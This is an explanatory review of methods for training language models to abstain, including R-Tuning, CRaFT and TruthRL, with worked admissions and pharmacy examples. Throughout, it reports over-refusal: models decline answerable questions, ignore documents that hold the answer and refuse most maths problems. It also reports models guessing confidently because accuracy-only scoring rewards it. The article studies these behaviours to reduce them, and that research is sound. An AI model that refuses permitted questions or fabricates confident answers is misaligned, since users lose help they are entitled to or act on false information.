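# Limits of refuse-or-answer training for language models, and the problem of partial uncertainty and source provenance

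## What refuse-or-answer training is, and three kinds of question it handles badly

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of what came before. When people ask these programs factual questions, some of the answers are fluent but false. Researchers call these answers hallucinations. For example, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. The chatbots answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", a closed-end investment fund and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots said that it did not know.

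Refuse-or-answer training is any training in which the target response to a question is either a full answer or a full abstention such as "I don't know". Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) criticize this choice as the "answer-or-abstain dichotomy" in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. The two responses work well enough when a question depends on a single fact that the model either has or lacks, but they work badly when the model has only part of the answer, when its documents disagree, or when the reader needs to know where the answer came from.

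### How a model learns to answer, and to decline

Developers usually build a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in an enormous body of text. The model learns facts along the way because they help with the prediction, but some facts are hard to learn like this. Kalai and colleagues contrast country capitals, which appear often in the text, with the birthday of a private person who appears only in one obituary. In a simplified setting, they prove that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong. Removing errors from the text does not eliminate the effect, and neither does adding examples of people admitting ignorance. Developers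 therefore have to teach a model to decline in the later stages.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect a much smaller set of instructions, each paired with a good response, and train the model to reproduce the responses. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that a pretrained model has broad knowledge but doesn't consistently follow instructions in a conversation. Fine-tuning teaches it to do so. If some of the responses are "I don't know", the model learns to output that too.

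In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model generates responses, and a score for each one adjusts the weights to favor responses that score well. The score can come from a second model that has learned to imitate human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from a rule that checks the answer. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) describes a procedure in which the model generates a response o to a question q with a known answer a. A fixed program compares o with a, and the result r(o, a) is the reward. Training raises the average reward over many questions.

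Plain right-or-wrong scoring trains a model to guess. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues make this argument about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, but it also applies to training rewards. Refuse-or-answer training changes one of the two later stages to counter this incentive. Developers add abstentions to the fine-tuning examples, or they reward an abstention more than an error.

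### Abstention and safety refusal

Abstention means declining to answer because the answer is unknown or uncertain. A chatbot also declines when someone asks for help with something harmful, and the two can look the same to the user. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) includes example prompts that show the difference. "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" calls for abstention because the novel is made up, so the model cannot know its author. "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and a single date would be a guess about which one the asker meant. With a request for a tutorial on picking a front door lock, the model may well have the information, and the reason to decline is that sharing it could help someone do harm.

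Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of matched prompts and compared the internal activity of six models when they refused for lack of knowledge and when they refused on safety grounds. Both kinds of refusal shifted the models' internal state in largely the same direction. At the layer of closest agreement, the cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 would mean identical directions. Features specific to each kind emerged mainly in later layers. Because the two kinds share so much of their direction, training one may disturb the other. Models lost a good deal of general ability when the researchers taught them safety refusals first and knowledge refusals second, but kept it when the order was reversed.

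*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses "abstention" more broadly, to include safety refusals, expressions of uncertainty and answers that set out several perspectives without choosing one. The broad sense is defensible, because a cautious answer does withhold something. But it groups "I don't know" with "the two sources disagree, and here is what each contains", although only the second gives the reader useful information.

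### Memory, documents and provenance

Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights. Supplied context is text that a person or a search tool has placed in the prompt, such as a policy document or web search results. Provenance is the source of a claim, which may be a named document, the training data or the model's own inference.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public guidelines for how its models should behave, includes two examples about parametric knowledge (OpenAI, 2025). In the first, a user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "hello", which is the fixed string of characters that a standard formula produces for that word. Programming tutorials often print this string, so a model can recall it, and under the guidelines it can simply give the answer. In the second, the user asks for the hash of "gremlin", which a model will not have memorised. The approved response is to admit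 uncertainty and point to a tool that computes hashes, and a wrong string violates the guidelines even if the model prefaces it with "I believe". A choice between answering and declining suits these questions because a partly correct hash is useless.

The same guidelines include an example that involves provenance, a question about the population of Paraguay. The approved response follows a web search and gives an estimate of just under 7 million, dated January 2025 and attributed to United Nations data. The faulty response gives 6.1 million, from the 2022 census, which OpenAI criticizes as probably out of date. But the faulty response also names its source, and a reader who sees "2022" has a reason to look for a newer figure.

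### Calibration and discrimination

To decline at the right moments, a model needs some signal of how likely its answer is to be correct. Calibration and discrimination are two different measures of how good that signal is. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct, and discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

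Yona and colleagues give an example of a model that is perfectly calibrated but whose confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The model attaches 60% confidence to every answer, and 60% of its answers are right. If it answers 100 questions, a filter that lets through only answers above a certain confidence level will either let through all 100, including the 40 errors, or block all 100, including the 60 right answers.

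A second model is also right on 60 questions out of 100. It gives 90% confidence to 60 of its answers, of which 54 are right, and 15% to the other 40, of which 6 are right. It is as well calibrated as the first model (54/60 = 0.9 and 6/40 = 0.15). But with this model, a rule that blocks every answer below 50% confidence gives the reader 54 right answers and 6 wrong ones, and withholds 6 right answers.

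Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, counting ties as half. A perfect separator would score 1.0. The first model scores 0.5, which is chance, and the second scores about 0.88. Real models mostly score between these two on the factual tests that Yona and colleagues review. Refuse-or-answer training depends on discrimination because it has to sort individual questions into those to answer and those to refuse, and a correct average error rate does not identify which questions to refuse.

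### One admissions question, three ways to fail it

Suppose a university's admissions assistant is a language model with the university's documents in its prompt. In one message, a student asks whether their overseas degree qualifies, what English test score they need, and whether their average of 70% is high enough. This example comes from *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), a small pilot study of questions that the supplied material only partly covers.

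In the first case, the documents cover the degree and the English score but contain nothing about averages. To answer in full, the model must also judge whether the 70% average is high enough, which it can do only from memory or by guessing. If it gets this wrong, the applicant may pay a fee to apply for a course that will reject them, or give up on one that would have accepted them. Abstaining entirely avoids this error but also withholds two answers that were in the prompt.

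Suppose the model has a 95% chance of being right on each of the two covered parts and a 50% chance on the third. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole reply is right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5, or about 45%. A rule that permits answers only above 50% would withhold the whole reply because of the third part. Each further part with any doubt attached lowers the figure, so longer questions are even more likely to be refused.

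Now suppose the documents cover all three parts but disagree about one. The course web page gives a minimum English score of 6.5, and the department's handbook gives 7.0. If the assistant answers "6.5", an applicant with exactly that score stops preparing and may lose the place. If it answers "7.0", the same applicant may pay to retake the test unnecessarily. "I don't know" is little better, because it leaves out that 7.0 would satisfy both documents and that one email to the admissions office would resolve the disagreement.

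Adding a percentage to the single answer does not solve the problem either, because "6.5, with 50% confidence" still leaves out the other score. The uncertainty comes from the documents, so even a model with perfect recall would face it. Wen and colleagues list knowledge conflicts among the situations in which a system should abstain. This is reasonable under their broad definition of abstention, which would include reporting both scores without choosing. But in refuse-or-answer training, abstaining means giving a stock sentence, so the applicant gets neither score.

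In the last case, the assistant correctly replies that the applicant needs 6.5. But the applicant cannot tell whether the model read the figure in the current documents or recalled it from an older page in its training data, because the reply is the same either way. Entry requirements change, so a remembered figure needs checking before anyone relies on it, even if it happens to be right this year, while a figure from the current page mostly does not. Mohammadi makes a similar complaint about replies that mix sourced and remembered material, where the reader cannot tell which sentences rest on the source.

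Declining would make no sense here, because the answer is right. The reward r(o, a) compares the response with the reference answer and doesn't account for where the response came from. A model that reads the figure earns the same reward as one that remembers it, as long as the two figures agree, so training doesn't encourage the model to read the figure.

Developers could adapt refuse-or-answer training to handle some of these cases. The method doesn't fix the size of a question, so they could split the admissions message into three parts and let the model answer or decline each one, which would deal with the missing rule on averages. For the conflicting documents, they could write "the web page gives 6.5 and the handbook 7.0" as the reference answer, and a model could learn to produce it. But someone would have to write such targets and build a checker that recognises them, and the training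 would then have more kinds of output than answering and declining.

Kalai and colleagues call their scheme of correct, incorrect and abstaining responses "deliberately simple". OpenAI's 2025 guidelines go beyond it by ranking a hedged right answer above no answer, and no answer above a hedged wrong one. They also suggest placing a qualifier next to the doubtful part of a reply, but the ranking has no level for a reply that is right in two parts out of three, or for one that is right and traceable to a source. In October 2026 OpenAI revised the guidelines, which now ask models to be transparent about what they know and do not know. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company conceded that its models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

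Researchers have proposed four ways to address these problems. Some would keep the two outputs but improve the training, with more accurate labels for what a model can answer and rewards that make declining worthwhile. Others, including Yona and colleagues, would have the model answer and state how confident it is. A third proposal is for the model to answer the parts it knows and decline only the rest. A fourth is for it to report its sources and any disagreement between them, so that the reader can judge which to trust.

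## Teaching a model to decline by relabelling the questions it gets wrong

Refusal tuning still limits a model to answering or abstaining, but tries to sort questions between the two more accurately. Developers give the model questions with known answers, change the target to an abstention for the ones it gets wrong, and fine-tune it on the resulting dataset.

The case for training a model to decline is strongest where a wrong answer does much more harm than a missing one, for example when a pharmacy's chatbot can hand a question to a pharmacist instead of answering it. The method takes little work because the labels come from the model's own mistakes and nobody has to write new responses. Grading is also easy, because a program can search for a phrase such as "I don't know" and compare every other response with an answer key. An abstention also gives readers nothing false to act on, whereas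 they may still act on a wrong answer that is hedged.

### R-Tuning, step by step

The best-known version of this method is *R-Tuning*, by Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023). They had a pretrained model answer every question in a training set once, then used the reference answers to split the questions into a "certain" set, which the model got right, and an "uncertain" set, which it got wrong. After each question they added the correct answer, a query about whether the model was sure, and the words "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain set. They then fine-tuned the model to reproduce the answer and the closing phrase.

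The main version of R-Tuning keeps the correct answer in the training target and adds a phrase to it. One example in the paper asks where Blaine Willenborg was born. The correct answer is Miami, but a model with ordinary fine-tuning answered "New York". If this question were in the uncertain set, its target would be "Miami" plus "I am unsure". A variant in the appendix replaces the answer with one of 16 phrases, such as "It is not known", and later papers often describe R-Tuning as if it worked this way, replacing the answer with "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues preferred to keep the answer because replacement discards correct answers that the model could learn from, and because a model trained on the variant can give an answer or express doubt but not both.

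Only the variant is strictly refuse-or-answer training. The main version produces an answer marked "sure" or "unsure", and Zhang and colleagues list the lack of finer confidence levels as a limitation.

They tested three models of 3 to 13 billion parameters on nine datasets. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, the largest model with the replacement variant answered 44% of the questions and got 87% of those right. Out of 100 questions, that is about 38 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 56 abstentions. With ordinary fine-tuning, the same model answered everything and got about 67 right and 33 wrong. The variant avoided about 28 errors but gave up about 28 right answers, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, as in the pharmacy, but not in a pub quiz. The variant did badly on MMLU, a set of exam-style multiple-choice questions, where the 7-billion-parameter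 model answered fewer than 10% of the questions and still got more than half of those wrong.

For the main version, the researchers ranked answers by the model's confidence and scored, out of 100, how consistently correct answers ranked above wrong ones. On ParaRel topics absent from training, the largest model scored 77.3 after R-Tuning and 64.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with R-Tuning (74.6 against 78.1). The clearest gains came on questions with no answer, such as why mice can catch cats. The largest model refused 96% of one such set after R-Tuning and 6% after ordinary fine-tuning, although the prompt for the ordinary model allowed it to refuse.

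### Two similar questions with opposite targets

Suppose the training set asks for the birthplaces of two minor tennis players, and developers sample ten of the model's answers to each question. The model gets the first question right 6 times and the second 4 times. If the cutoff is one half, the training target for the first question remains the correct answer, while the target for the second becomes "I don't know".

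The model may be equally accurate on both birthplaces. If it gets a question right half the time in the long run, it will still get 4 or fewer right in about 38% of ten-answer samples. Labelling from a single attempt, as R-Tuning does, is noisier. If the model's true accuracy is 60% on one birthplace and 40% on the other, there is a 16% chance that single-attempt labelling replaces the first answer with an abstention and keeps the second.

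More samples would reduce this noise, but the label would still be too coarse. The question with 4 right answers out of 10 gets the same target as one the model never gets right, and the question with 6 gets the same target as one it always gets right. A model that follows its training perfectly withholds 40 correct answers on 100 questions of the first kind, and on 100 of the second kind it gives 40 wrong answers in the same tone it uses for facts it has firmly memorised.

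### Conflicting and outdated labels

This kind of training often leads to over-refusal, where the model declines questions it could have answered correctly. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) trace over-refusal to two faults in the labels.

They call the first "static conflict". A model represents each question as a long list of numbers, and similar questions have similar lists. The researchers found many pairs of questions with nearly identical lists but opposite targets, like the questions about the two tennis players. A model can't learn a clean rule from such pairs, so it starts to decline questions that merely resemble the ones it got wrong.

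The second fault, dynamic conflict, arises because fine-tuning changes what the model can answer. Developers set the labels before training, so a question's target may still be "I don't know" after the model can answer it. Zhu and colleagues measured this with a "rehearsal", in which they fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on questions it already answered well, then retested it on the rest. On MMLU, correctness rose for 69% of the questions that had started below 0.5.

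That figure probably overstates the problem. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured correctness as the probability the model gave to the right letter, and they counted any rise as an improvement. A rise from 0.20 to 0.21 counts, but it doesn't make the old label wrong. On TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, they measured correctness as the share of right answers in ten samples, and only 12% to 23% improved.

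Their remedy, Certainty Represented Knowledge Flow (CRaFT), filters the training questions in two steps. It first drops any low-scoring question whose correctness rose or stayed level during the rehearsal. It then selects by certainty, which for open-ended questions is how closely the model's ten answers agree, whether or not they are right. CRaFT keeps the well-answered questions with the highest certainty and the badly answered ones with the lowest. The table gives results for the Llama 3 model, trained on data from MMLU and TriviaQA. Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, is used to test whether the behavior carries over.

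| Test | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | None | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| | Standard refusal tuning | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% |
| | CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% |
| TriviaQA | None | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% |
| | Standard refusal tuning | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% |
| | CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% |
| Natural Questions | None | 40.3% | 59.7% | 0% |
| | Standard refusal tuning | 17.2% | 25.6% | 57.2% |
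| | CRaFT | 19.0% | 27.5% | 53.5% |

Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a cure for over-refusal, but on the first two tests it made the model decline more often and give fewer right answers. Their summary score still improved. It equals the share of right answers minus k times the share of wrong ones, where k is the untrained model's ratio of right to wrong answers. On MMLU, k is about 2, so each error cancels two right answers, and answering raises the score only if the chance of being right is above about 67%. CRaFT gave up 10.6 points of right answers to avoid 12 points of errors, which raises this score substantially but would raise a score with equal weights by only 1.4 points.

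### Removing the questions near the boundary

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, discarded most of the training questions. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal representation of a question to predict whether the model will answer correctly. Its training data were 10,000 TriviaQA questions that the model had already attempted. A question's distance from the probe's boundary between known and unknown questions indicates how clear-cut the case is. The researchers applied the probe to the remaining questions and kept only the 25% farthest from the boundary. They left the answers unchanged for questions on the known side and replaced the rest with "I don't know".

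The main score, out of 100, combines answering known questions and declining unknown ones. On TriviaQA, the Qwen3-8B model scored 75.0 with the replacement form of R-Tuning and 77.6 with the new method. When the researchers trained on the 25% of questions nearest the boundary instead, the score fell to 73.2, which supports their claim that these labels are mostly noise. The probe accounts for only part of the gain, because the model scored 76.2 with a simpler filter that keeps a question only if the model gets it right in all ten samples or in none.

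Both filters remove the tennis players from the training set. This gives cleaner examples of knowing and not knowing, but users will still ask about tennis players, and the model still has only two ways to respond. In another experiment, An and colleagues varied the share of training questions that kept their answers. As that share rose, both right answers and errors increased. They conclude that this kind of fine-tuning can't eliminate both over-refusal and hallucination.

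Refusal training also works less well on confident errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The model strongly associates Obama with Chicago, and its internal activity during this error is much like its activity during real recall. Models trained to refuse errors with no such association behind them learned to refuse 82% of them, but the figure was only 33% for errors that came from a strong false association. Filtering by distance doesn't help if a confident error lies among questions the model answers correctly, and CRaFT tends to leave confident errors out of training altogether because it favours badly answered questions with low certainty.

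### Adjusting the threshold after training

Training on mixed labels preserves some information about partial knowledge. If half of a group of similar questions have "I don't know" as their target, the model minimises its training loss by giving that response a probability of about one half. In ordinary text generation, however, the model outputs either an answer or "I don't know", and the reader never sees the probability.

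*Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) makes this number usable. It puts a marker at the start of every training response, one for refusals and another for answers. The fine-tuned model predicts a marker before it writes anything else, and it declines if the probability of the refusal marker reaches a threshold set by the operator. The pharmacy can choose a low threshold and the pub quiz a high one, without retraining the model.

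The researchers also used separate markers for five kinds of refusal. Lowering the threshold for two of them raised refusals of questions with no definite answer from 86% to 94%, while wrongful refusals of answerable questions rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. With a single marker for all refusals, the same low threshold raised wrongful refusals from 13.3% to 22.8%.

The training examples mattered as much as the markers. When Jain and colleagues added about 1,000 questions that the model can answer but that resemble ones it should refuse, wrongful refusals in the single-marker model fell from 33% to 13%. An and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice, to avoid borderline cases, but the two findings are compatible. Jain and colleagues took their refusal examples from fixed categories, such as incomplete questions and unsafe requests, so they could reliably label even the questions that closely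 resembled them. Labels for what a particular model remembers are least reliable in borderline cases.

### When the prompt contains documents

All these labels record what a model can answer from memory, but many deployed models also receive search results or other documents. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested refusal tuning in that setting. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters received ten irrelevant passages with each question. Before refusal tuning, it declined 35.5% of the questions it should have been able to answer from memory. After the replacement form of R-Tuning, it declined 67.8%.

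The researchers then put irrelevant passages into the training prompts and kept the correct answer as the target wherever the model knew it. Over-refusal in the same test fell to 27%. But when one of the ten passages did contain the answer, this model answered correctly or properly refused 78.7% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the model without refusal tuning. Zhou and colleagues explain that models with refusal training tend to ignore the helpful passage and decline questions they can't answer from memory. In the admissions example, the model would decline to state the required English score even though the prompt includes the web page that gives it. Whether a question should be labelled "unknown" depends on the prompt as well as the question, so a label based on the question alone becomes wrong when the prompt includes a document with the answer.

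Other models trained to abstain show a similar drawback. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that use both retrieved documents and memory, tests Trust-Align 3B, a model fine-tuned for better abstention. Fine-tuning raised its rate of correct abstentions from 36% to 89%, but it then attempted only 44% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49% to 23%. Before fine-tuning, it had correctly answered 43% of the questions that it later wrongly declined.

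One response is to limit this loss in advance. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method for declining as many unanswerable questions as possible while losing no more than a set share of the answers that were right before. The method leaves the answering model unchanged and adds a step that can withhold an answer but not rewrite it. Developers can then see which correct answers are lost, but a user whose answer is withheld still gets nothing in its place.

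### Rewriting what the examples teach

Only some of the examples in a fine-tuning set have much effect on whether a model declines. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to look for these examples in the training data of four open models. Influence functions estimate how a model's behavior would change if one training example counted slightly more. Some of the examples they found had taught the model to answer when it should have declined. In one, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know?", and the response confidently compares them.

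Deleting the influential examples, or counting them twice, had weak and inconsistent effects on abstention. Rewriting their responses worked much better. The models declined more of the unanswerable questions when the researchers replaced the responses in 2.5% of the training data with abstentions, and fewer when the replacements encouraged answering. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had smaller effects in both directions. The gains were mostly on questions with no known answer or a false premise, the two types the researchers had used to select the examples, and were much smaller on questions that lacked necessary context.

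This suggests that a modest number of well-chosen responses can change a model's behavior, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to do more than answer or decline. But Luo and colleagues tested the method only on abstention and safety refusal, where each rewritten response pushes the model either to decline or to answer. They note that the method best suits behaviors with clear targets like these, and a response that is half answer and half doubt is harder to specify.

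In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) used a finer-grained method. They split each training response into separate claims and tested whether the base model could recall each one by asking five differently worded questions and sampling two answers to each. Another model then rewrote the response without the claims that failed, or turned it into a refusal if too little remained. They reason that training a model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it to guess. The same reasoning counts against the main version of R-Tuning, which trains the model on the correct answers to questions it got wrong.

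They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on the rewritten responses and asked it for biographies of 500 people. A fact-checking program could support 56% of its claims, up from 36% with ordinary fine-tuning on the original responses. But refusals rose from 4 to 252, and the total number of supported claims fell by about half. Almost all the refusals were for people about whom the ordinary model had invented facts, so many were justified.

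Each claim still gets one of two labels, and the rewriting removes unknown claims without noting the removal. If a biography omits a birth year, the reader can't tell whether the model was unsure of it or left it out for another reason.

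## Rewarding correct answers above refusals and refusals above errors

Relabelling requires developers to decide in advance which questions a model should refuse. They can instead change the scoring so that correct answers score highest, refusals lower and errors lowest. The model then learns from its own results when refusing scores better than answering. People who favor this approach think that answering and refusing are adequate options, and that models guess because most tests score guessing above refusing.

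There is a practical case for limiting a model to answering or refusing. Someone who asks a pharmacy's chatbot for a dose needs either the dose or a referral, and may not know what to do with "60% confident". Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get every question wrong and still be perfectly calibrated if it attached 0% confidence to every answer. They argue that withholding such answers is often better, especially when users disregard low-confidence warnings.

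### Why guessing wins under right-or-wrong grading

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing has a higher expected score than refusing on any question graded right or wrong, not just in the earlier one-in-ten example, because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being correct. This holds even for a model that correctly estimates its chance of guessing someone's birthday at 1 in 365.

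OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of this research, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors. With one point for a correct answer, zero for a refusal and minus one for an error, o4-mini would score -51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score -4.

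Kalai and colleagues also examined ten evaluations that popular leaderboards use and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Under WildBench's grading instructions, an unhelpful response scores 3 or 4 out of 10 and a fair response with factual errors scores 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could score below a hallucination. The researchers doubt that more hallucination tests would change much as long as the main rankings reward guessing, because developers use those rankings to decide which models and training methods to keep.

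### Setting a threshold with the score

Their proposed score gives 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error, where t is between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p on average and abstaining earns t. Answering is therefore better when p is above t, which is why they call t the correctness threshold.

An equivalent version penalizes errors. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 - t gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and -L for an error, where L = t/(1 - t). The penalty L is 1 at a threshold of t = 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9.

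Suppose t is 0.75 and the model has a 60% chance of being right. Answering scores 0.6 on average and abstaining scores 0.75, so the model should abstain. It should also abstain in the penalty version, where answering scores 0.6 × 1 - 0.4 × 3 = -0.6 on average and abstaining scores 0. If t were 0.5, the same model should answer, because 0.6 is more than 0.5.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses another equivalent scale, on which a correct answer scores 1 - t, an error scores -t and an abstention scores 0. At a threshold of t = 0.85, a correct answer scores only 0.15 and an error scores -0.85. The paper notes that the rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model estimates its chance of being right accurately. A model that estimates its chance at 90% when it is really 60% will answer under all three versions, and will score worse on average than if it had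 abstained.

No single value of t suits every question. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. They propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an "open rubric". The prompt might state that an error loses as many points as a correct answer gains, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Or it might state that only correct answers count, so the model should make its best guess.

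The scoring instruction in the prompt can greatly change how often a model answers. In the researchers' own run of SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of questions right and 20.8% wrong when the prompt contained no scoring rule. When the prompt said that only correct answers count, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and its accuracy passed o4-mini's 20.2%. It answered about 62 more questions in every hundred but got only about 6 of them right, so most of its earlier abstentions were justified.

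### A test of stated rules on four models

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether different scoring rules would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method was a simple consistency check in which a model answered each question twice and then judged whether its responses agreed. If they did, the model kept its first response. Otherwise, it abstained.

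The table gives GPT-5's average scores.

| Scoring rule | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, rule not stated | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Penalty of 1 per error, rule not stated | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Accuracy only, rule stated | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Penalty of 1 per error, rule stated | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The first two rows imply that the check cut GPT-5's errors from about 44% of questions to about 14% and lowered accuracy by 7 points. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check, but with a penalty of 1 it looks like a clear improvement, whether or not the prompt states the rule.

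Much of the benefit therefore comes from the penalty. Stating the rule also helped. Without the check, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. The small gain in the third row is weaker evidence for stated rules because the researchers changed the method for that condition. Abstaining makes no sense when only correct answers count, so they had the model pick the better of its two responses.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. With a penalty of 3, a model needs at least three right answers for every error to break even. The models did abstain more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough, which Kalai and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. Stating a threshold does not guarantee that a model obeys it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) is among the work that tests this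 directly.

Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely specify a confidence threshold. A test with no stated rule is closer to ordinary use, where the model has to estimate how much harm an error would do.

### TruthRL and its 50% threshold

Developers can also use the three-level ranking as a training reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and -1 for an error. An answer with a chance p of being right earns p - (1 - p), or 2p - 1, on average. This is more than the 0 for abstaining only if p is above 50%.

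*TIAR* (2026) criticizes this threshold for not varying with the difficulty of the training questions. It proposes an abstention reward that depends on how often the model's attempts at a question succeed. The reward is 1 if all attempts fail and falls to 0 if half succeed.

TruthRL uses GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that generates a group of responses to each question. Training makes responses with above-average rewards for the group more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Suppose a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer. Under a right-or-wrong reward, both get -1, so training favors neither. Under the three-level reward, the abstention gets 0 and the wrong answer gets -1, so training moves the model toward abstaining.

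In larger groups, abstaining becomes more likely if errors outnumber right answers and less likely if right answers outnumber errors. For example, if eight responses include three right answers, four errors and one abstention, the average reward is -1/8, so the abstention is slightly above average. With four right answers and three errors, the average is +1/8 and the abstention is slightly below it. The right answers are above average in both groups, so the model can get better at answering a question while it is also learning whether to decline it, which fixed labels don't allow.

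Wei and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows results on CRAG for the larger model, Llama 3.1, with retrieved documents in the prompt. The refusal-tuned model was trained with the replacement form of R-Tuning and was taught to abstain only on questions it had got wrong in all 256 attempts.

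| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Refusal tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

TruthRL produced about 4 fewer right answers and about 20 fewer errors per hundred questions than the right-or-wrong reward. On a subset of very hard questions, it declined to answer 84.5% and got the rest wrong. The tradeoff was less favorable without documents. Across the four test sets, the Qwen model's errors fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%.

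TruthRL and refusal tuning differed most on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unlike the training questions. The refusal-tuned model declined 91.3% of them and solved 2.4%. TruthRL declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than the untrained model. Wei and colleagues also tried giving a reward of +1 for abstaining on questions the model had never answered correctly before training. This worsened the results on CRAG, probably because the labels stayed fixed as the model learned. Zhu and colleagues found that fixed labels were also a weakness of refusal tuning.

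### Choosing the reward for an abstention

Wei and colleagues also tested abstention rewards of -0.5 and +0.5, and concluded that 0 gives the best balance. With +1 for a right answer and -1 for an error, an abstention reward of -0.5 sets the threshold at 25%, and a reward of +0.5 sets it at 75%. As expected, the models abstained more often when the reward was higher, declining 15.4% of the CRAG questions at -0.5, 24.0% at 0 and 33.7% at +0.5.

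The conclusion that an abstention reward of 0 is best depends on how the researchers compared the models. Their "truthfulness" score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the same as the TruthRL reward. It favors a model with a threshold of 50%. With a penalty of 3 per error, which corresponds to a threshold of 75%, the model trained with a reward of 0 got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong, so it scores 56.6 - 3 × 19.4 = -1.6 per hundred questions. The model trained with +0.5 got 50.5% right and 15.8% wrong, so it scores +3.1. Developers who care more about avoiding errors should therefore choose the higher reward, and the experiment suggests that they can get roughly the behavior they reward.

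### How training can end in constant refusal

The three-level reward doesn't always work this well. Suppose an abstention earns 0.4, a right answer 1 and an error 0, and a model starts out solving 20% of its problems. An attempt earns 0.2 on average, less than abstaining does, so training pushes the model toward abstaining on everything before it has learned which problems it can solve. Once it abstains nearly every time, it has almost no successes to learn from.

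*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains this problem mathematically. The gradient, which determines how far each training step changes the model, shrinks in proportion to the probability left for the other outcomes. If the model abstains 99.9% of the time, the gradient that could move it back toward answering is very small.

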